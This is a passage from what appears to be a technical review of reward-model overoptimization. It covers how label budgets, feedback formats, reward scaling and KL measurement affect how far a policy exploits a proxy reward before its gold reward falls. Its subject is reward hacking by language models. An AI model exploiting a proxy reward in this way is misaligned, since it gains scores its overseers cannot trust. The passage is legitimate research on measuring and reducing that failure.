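The theory fits the experiment less well than the R² values suggest. Best-of-8,192 sampling reaches a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. If every label were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the KL limit would set the ceiling from about 1,500 comparisons onward, and more labels would not raise it. Yet peak gold reward kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. This is consistent with the theory if each label is relevant to at most 0.5% of prompts, though real gains could also rise beneath a flat ceiling. The test prompts were also new, so the proxy could not simply pick a labeled response and had to generalize from the labeled ones.

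Aouad and colleagues swept KL divergence at every budget, making theirs the most complete measurement so far of the effect of label quantity, but they used only comparisons. Each labeled response appeared in one pair, so the number of responses was always twice the number of labels, and the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

### Extending the ceiling to other formats

The following extension is an inference from the proof, not a result that Aouad and colleagues state. The M part of the ceiling depends only on which responses have labels. It already allows the policy to know their exact rewards, so binary labels play no role in it. Exact ratings face the same kind of ceiling, with M responses in place of 2M:

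σ√(2 log(1 + pM)).

The ceiling for 3,000 exact ratings with p = 1 is 4.0 standard deviations, slightly below the 4.2 for 3,000 comparisons. The ceilings are identical when both formats use the same number of responses.

The formats differ in how closely a policy can approach the ceiling. M exact ratings rank M responses. If the experimenter chooses the pairs in advance, M noiseless comparisons guarantee a full ranking of only about √(2M) responses, because nothing but a direct comparison can separate two neighbors in the ranking. These are the average gains from choosing the best-looking labeled response, with p = 1 and no KL limit:

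| Budget | Responses labeled | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 comparisons, covering every pair | 77 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 ten-point ratings, all grades equally common | 3,000 | 1.8 |
| 3,000 exact ratings | 3,000 | 3.5 |

The ten-point ratings hold up to 10,000 bits, more than three times as many as the comparisons, but they give the lowest gain. About 300 responses share the top grade, and the policy has no information for choosing among them. Most of the bits describe differences among worse responses. A finer scale near the top would help more than a longer scale overall.

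Choosing the pairs differently could also improve the result from comparisons. If each pair could depend on earlier results, a knockout tournament with 3,000 noiseless comparisons would find the best of 3,001 responses, as exact ratings would. A different set of pairs chosen in advance might also exceed 2.4 without producing a full ranking.

The ceiling does not apply to demonstrations and corrections, because the labeler chooses or writes the response knowing what makes it good. A single comparison can gain at most 1.5 standard deviations, while a single demonstration as good as the best of 10,000 random responses gains about 3.9. But producing that demonstration in a gold-reward experiment may take 10,000 gold scores, and counting it as one label leaves them out of the budget. Best-of-N pairs are also undercounted unless the budget includes all N responses.

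We can learn little about critiques from the extension, because the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one response gives no information about another. A critique can state a general rule, such as that a summary must report a close vote accurately, which applies to responses that nobody has labeled. The theory leaves out this kind of generalization, which is where richer feedback should help most. It may partly explain why Ye and Benton needed fewer expert samples, although they counted a long assessment as one sample.

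### A curve over label budgets

Comparing two feedback formats at one budget can give results that depend heavily on the budget's unit. Depending on the unit, the earlier matches equated 3,000 comparisons with anywhere from 900 to 6,000 ratings. If the ratings were exact, the ceiling would be 3.7 standard deviations with 900 ratings and 4.2 with 6,000, so the choice of unit alone could produce a 13% difference between the formats.

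Gao and colleagues' proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a test with a smaller budget might only show which format starts to work with the fewest labels. The best format could also change as the budget grows, as the best N did in Pukdee and colleagues' synthetic test.

Each format therefore needs a curve of peak gold reward against the number of labels, from about 1,000 to 300,000, with a full KL sweep at every budget. If the number of bits, responses or seconds per label is constant within a format, the same runs can be used for every definition of a fair match, because converting units only shifts the format's curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. A format whose curve stays higher after every plausible shift is better regardless of the unit. If the order changes with the shift, researchers should report the unit and the budget at which each format leads.

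## Reward scale and the measurement of optimization

In a gold-reward experiment, one model supplies the gold reward for every feedback format, so gold scores share a scale, but proxy scores do not. A proxy might score a typical response from the initial policy at −3 if it was trained on comparisons, at 4.5 if it was trained on seven-point ratings, and at 0.5 if it applies a rubric. The difference in scale affects the gap between proxy and gold scores and, with some optimizers, how far the policy moves.

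### What each format fixes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would still fit the data after unlimited feedback of a given kind. They studied agents that act over many steps. For single responses to one prompt, their results reduce to this:

| Feedback | What unlimited data would fix | What stays open |
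|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | The reward of every response | Nothing |
| Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise | The differences between rewards | An added constant |
| Choices between gambles over responses | The relative sizes of the differences | An added constant and the unit |
| Noiseless comparisons | The order of the responses | Any change that keeps the order |
| Demonstrations from a perfect expert | The best response | The order of all the others |

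Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the error rate depends on the reward gap. If a judge with rationality coefficient β = 1 prefers A to B 88% of the time, we can infer that the gap is 2, but if a noiseless judge always prefers A, we can infer only that A is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring the gap relies on the exact form of the noise and on many repeated judgments of each pair. It also requires knowing β, since a gap of 1 with β = 2 gives 88% too.

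The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Judges compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether answers to one prompt are better than answers to another.

Ratings and rubric scores have a fixed zero and unit, but they also have a ceiling, such as 7 on a seven-point scale or 1 on a rubric. If each prompt has its own rubric, a score of 0.8 may represent different levels of quality on different prompts.

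### Three corrections to the proxy-gold gap

Suppose that three proxies each raise their own score by two standard deviations, while gold reward rises from 0 to 0.5 on a scale where its standard deviation is 1. These are the gaps in this invented case:

| Proxy | Initial mean (standard deviation) | Final mean | Raw gap | Gap after recentering | Gap after recentering and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
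| Comparisons | −3.0 (3.0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Ratings | 4.5 (1.0) | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rubric | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.80 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.5 |

The raw gaps make ratings look worst and the rubric best, although the policies have made equivalent gains. Recentering, which subtracts the initial policy's average, removes the arbitrary zero. It also removes the separate constant for each prompt if the prompts are the same before and after optimization. The units still differ, so the comparison proxy now looks worst. Dividing by the standard deviation gives all three proxies the same gap.

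Scaling proxy scores to unit variance can also introduce errors. Suppose a proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the arbitrary constants it adds for each prompt have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. The overall standard deviation is then 2.2, and dividing by it would shrink a gain of 2 to 0.9. Experimenters should therefore use the standard deviation within prompts.

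Stretching a proxy's scores to unit variance causes a second error when the proxy makes cautious predictions. Suppose the gold reward has a variance of 1 and a proxy trained by regression predicts three-quarters of that variance, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.87. If the proxy is well calibrated, responses that it scores at 1.73 have an average gold reward of 1.73, and the gap between proxy and gold reward is zero. Stretching the scores to unit variance would turn 1.73 into 2 and create a gap of 0.27, even though the proxy had made no systematic error.

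Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling only the gold reward to unit variance and recalibrating the proxies. Recalibration applies a single multiplier, which can correct a proxy whose score differences are all too large or too small by the same factor, but not a curved relationship, such as ratings that flatten near the top grade. If the initial policy averages 5.5 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1, its average rating can rise by at most 1.5 standard deviations. This ceiling limits the gap even if the policy exploits the proxy heavily.

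One correction that could work for every format is to score held-out responses from the initial policy with both rewards, then replace each proxy score with the average gold reward of the responses that received it. The gap between an optimized policy's converted proxy score and its gold reward would then measure how much less gold reward it earns than the initial policy's responses with the same proxy score. The correction is weak at the top of the scale, because an optimized policy can score higher than any held-out response, leaving no gold average to substitute.

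*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) simplifies its analysis by converting proxy scores to ranks among the initial policy's responses. This puts all proxies without ties on the same scale from 0 to 1. But ranks can't measure how far a policy has gone beyond the best of the initial responses, and a short rubric produces many ties.

### How scale changes the trained policy

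Best-of-n makes the same choices after any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the score differences. It maximizes

average proxy reward − λ × KL,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. As before, the optimal policy weights each response's initial probability by exp(reward/λ). Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights equally, so it has no effect. Tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing λ by three.

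If proxy scores under the initial policy follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the amount of optimization has a simple formula.

1. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(reward/λ) moves its mean from m to m + s²/λ and leaves its standard deviation unchanged.
2. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is (difference in means)²/2s².
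3. Substituting s²/λ for the difference gives KL = s²/2λ².

The divergence between the score distributions equals the divergence between the policies, because the penalty changes the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor.

| Standard deviation of proxy scores | Penalty λ | KL at the optimum | Gain in proxy standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 nats | 1 |
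| 3 | 1 | 4.5 nats | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 nats | 1 |

Reward models trained on two feedback formats could rank every response identically but differ in reward scale, so that policies trained against them with the same KL penalty differ ninefold in KL. If gold reward peaks at a KL of 2 nats, one policy could stop short of the peak while the other passes it. An experimenter should therefore try several penalties for each format and compare the policies at the KL values they reach.

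Changing the shape of the reward also matters. Wang and colleagues replace a Bradley-Terry reward r with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a good reference response. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training on the raw reward makes the second response ten times as probable relative to the first as it was initially. The transformed reward raises its relative probability by only 1%. The order of the responses is the same in both cases.

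A small language model was optimized for helpfulness and harmlessness using PPO with a range of KL penalties. At the same KL, the transformed reward gave better results than the usual sum of raw rewards, according to evaluators not used for the training reward. Performance with the raw sum fell at high KL.

The transformed reward flattens above the reference response, much as a rating scale does near its top grade. A proxy trained on ratings could therefore withstand more optimization because of the shape of its reward, even if ratings contained no better information than comparisons. A run with a transformed comparison reward would test this explanation.

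Scale can also affect selection without any training. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(b × score). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that it reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. With b = 1 and two responses whose scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Tripling the scores raises this to 95%. Scale also affects ordinary best-of-n if the reward is a sum of proxies from several formats, because the proxy with the most widely spread scores has the most influence.

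### KL as a measure of optimization

Plotting gold reward against KL avoids the problem of proxy scale, but KL includes every change in a policy, even changes that don't affect reward. Suppose the initial policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". Always using "Sure" raises KL by 0.69 nats without improving the answers. If the initial policy also answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, always giving the right answer raises KL by the same amount.

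Optimizers differ in how much KL their unhelpful changes add, and reinforcement learning adds far more than best-of-n for a similar gain. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL rose roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n and with the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, though it gave consistent trends within one algorithm.

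The two optimizers looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward may therefore be a better axis for comparing optimizers that use the same proxy, but it is a poor axis for comparing feedback formats because their proxy rewards have different scales.

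Experiments that use one algorithm to compare feedback formats should also keep its settings the same. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which also slows its movement away from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why. Changing PPO's settings between formats could therefore change the gold reward at a given KL.

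Under best-of-n, the formula log n − (n−1)/n can overstate the KL, as the earlier example of two equally likely outputs showed. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the initial policy's most likely response. With n = 1,000 and no response more likely than one in 100 million, the error is at most 0.02 nats. The error can be much larger for short answers. If the highest-scoring answer has an initial probability of 1%, the true KL can't exceed 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

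They propose an estimator that uses ε, the initial probability of the response that best-of-n selects. Writing q for 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ, the estimate is

(1−q) × [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + q log(q/ε),

averaged over many selections. At n = 1,000 it gives 4.6 nats for ε = 1% and 5.88 for ε = 0.1%. Numerical tests suggest that the average never falls below the true KL, but they have not proved this.

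Their analysis assumes that no two responses have the same reward, so it doesn't fix the problem of ties. For rubric scores, there is an exact alternative if best-of-n breaks ties at random. Let pⱼ be the share of initial responses with score j, and let Fⱼ be the share with score j or lower. Best-of-n then selects score j with probability qⱼ = Fⱼⁿ − Fⱼ₋₁ⁿ, where Fⱼ₋₁ is the share with a lower score, and the divergence is

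KL = Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ).

With seven equally common scores and n = 64, this gives 1.9 nats, compared with 3.2 from the usual formula.

### Methods with no separate reward model

In direct alignment methods, such as DPO, the policy itself defines an implicit reward:

implicit reward = λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the initial policy, and λ plays the same role as the weight of a KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the implicit reward is exactly λ × KL. A plot of this proxy reward against KL is therefore a straight line whatever the labels were, so the proxy-gold gap is not informative. The gold curve still is.

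Rafailov and colleagues measured such curves in 2024 for DPO and two similar methods, with models of three sizes and seven values of λ. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With small values of λ, which allow more KL, the policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was more robust.

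They attribute the decline to responses that the data don't cover. In their simplest example, there are three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory labels: the first beats the second, and the second beats the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts almost all its probability on the third response, which nobody has judged.

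A 2025 follow-up, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used a gold reward model to label summaries and to evaluate the policies trained on those labels. With λ = 0.01, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to DPO's loss, which limits KL well only while the policy stays close to the initial one. Because the training responses come from the initial policy, the loss no longer constrains what the policy writes once it has changed.

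The proposed correction weights each training pair by how probable its responses are under the current policy relative to the initial policy, and caps extreme weights. At λ = 0.01, the corrected method stopped moving at a KL of about 30 nats and avoided the decline, while ordinary DPO went much further. At λ = 0.1, the corrected method moved further than the others. The same λ can therefore produce different amounts of optimization in different methods, which is another reason to measure KL directly. Both studies used only preference labels, so we can't tell from them how other formats would behave.

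### Summary measures can disagree

Which format comes out ahead can depend on how the experimenter summarizes the curves, even when each curve is well measured. In this invented example, both formats follow the best-of-n formula with coefficients α and β, up to a KL of 16 nats. Their calibrated proxy rewards rise in proportion to √KL.

| Measure | Format X | Format Y | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|
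| α (initial rise) | 1.0 | 0.6 | X |
| β (strength of the decline) | 0.25 | 0.10 | Y |
| Peak gold reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | X |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats | 9 nats | Y |
| Loss after the peak, by 16 nats | 1.0 | 0.1 | Y |
| Proxy reward at 16 nats | 4.2 | 5.4 | |
| Proxy-gold gap at 16 nats | 4.2 | 4.6 | X |

At 16 nats, format X has the smaller proxy-gold gap even though its policy is no better than it was at the start. Format Y's policy has kept most of its improvement, but its proxy overstates improvement by a larger amount.

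Peak gold reward is the most useful measure for a developer who can check quality during optimization and stop in time, while the drop in gold reward after the peak matters more to a developer who can't. The gap between proxy and gold reward shows how misleading the proxy's scores would be as a measure of progress.

The highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate peak gold reward, so the experimenter should choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and score it on another. The KL at the peak is hard to locate because the curve is nearly flat there. Format Y, for example, stays within 1% of its peak from 7.3 to 10.9 nats. However, the KL at the peak doesn't depend on the units of gold reward. Doubling every gold score doubles α, β, the peak and the loss after it, but leaves the peak at the same KL. The KL at the peak is therefore easier to compare across studies with different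 gold models than the height of the peak is.

A gold-reward curve may also have more than one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n, but this is too general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses in the bottom half of the proxy ranking, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. Average gold reward is then 0.51 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and almost 0 at n = 100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if average gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases, which is plausible for many proxies but worth checking.

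Another option is to compare each proxy with the best achievable result. Aminian and colleagues analyze regret, the difference between the true reward of an optimal policy and that of the policy under study. A gold-reward experiment can estimate a similar quantity at any n by using the gold reward to select from the same samples. If selecting with the gold reward raises the gold score by 2.0 and selecting with the proxy raises it by 1.2, the proxy captures 60% of the available gain. This percentage doesn't depend on the scale of either reward.

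### The degree of overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, summarize both curves in a single number, which they call the degree of overoptimization:

γ = area between the proxy and gold curves / area under the gold curve.

They fit both curves with the best-of-n formula. A value near zero means that the proxy tracks the gold reward closely.

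They measured γ for 14 existing reward models on 500 math problems, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 1,024, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. One version of γ used a strong reward model's scores as the gold reward, and the other used the correctness of the final answer. Reward models with a lower γ tended to produce better results under best-of-64 and PPO. For PPO, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in performance.

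The best-of-64 result on the same problems is weak evidence, since γ already reflects how well best-of-n performs on them. The correlations with PPO and with a separate set of exam problems are more informative, although the PPO runs covered at most ten reward models per policy. The reward models differed in training data and base model as well as feedback, so the experiment can't show that any feedback format caused a low γ.

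Differences in reward scale also complicate comparisons between formats. In the invented example, the areas under the two gold curves are equal, but γ is 2.2 for format X and 3.0 for format Y. Halving format Y's proxy scores would leave its best-of-n choices and gold reward unchanged, but it would lower its γ to 1.0 and reverse the ranking. Proxy curves are also harder to fit than gold curves, which adds uncertainty.

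Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs for a smaller test that would predict it. Comparing one human-written solution with one wrong GPT-4 solution, as RewardBench does, explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one policy. A test with three right and three wrong solutions from a variety of models explained 94%. In that test, a reward model was correct only if it scored every right solution above every wrong one.

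However, the tests that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO performance. One test explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. With so few reward models, this difference could be due to chance. But Kim and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Because γ depends on the optimizer and its settings, a test designed to predict γ perfectly may work only for the set-up in which γ was measured. They recommend using γ to check a benchmark, and warn against making it the end goal. The same warning applies to choosing a feedback format by its γ under best-of-n, since reinforcement learning may exploit errors that best-of-n rarely reaches.
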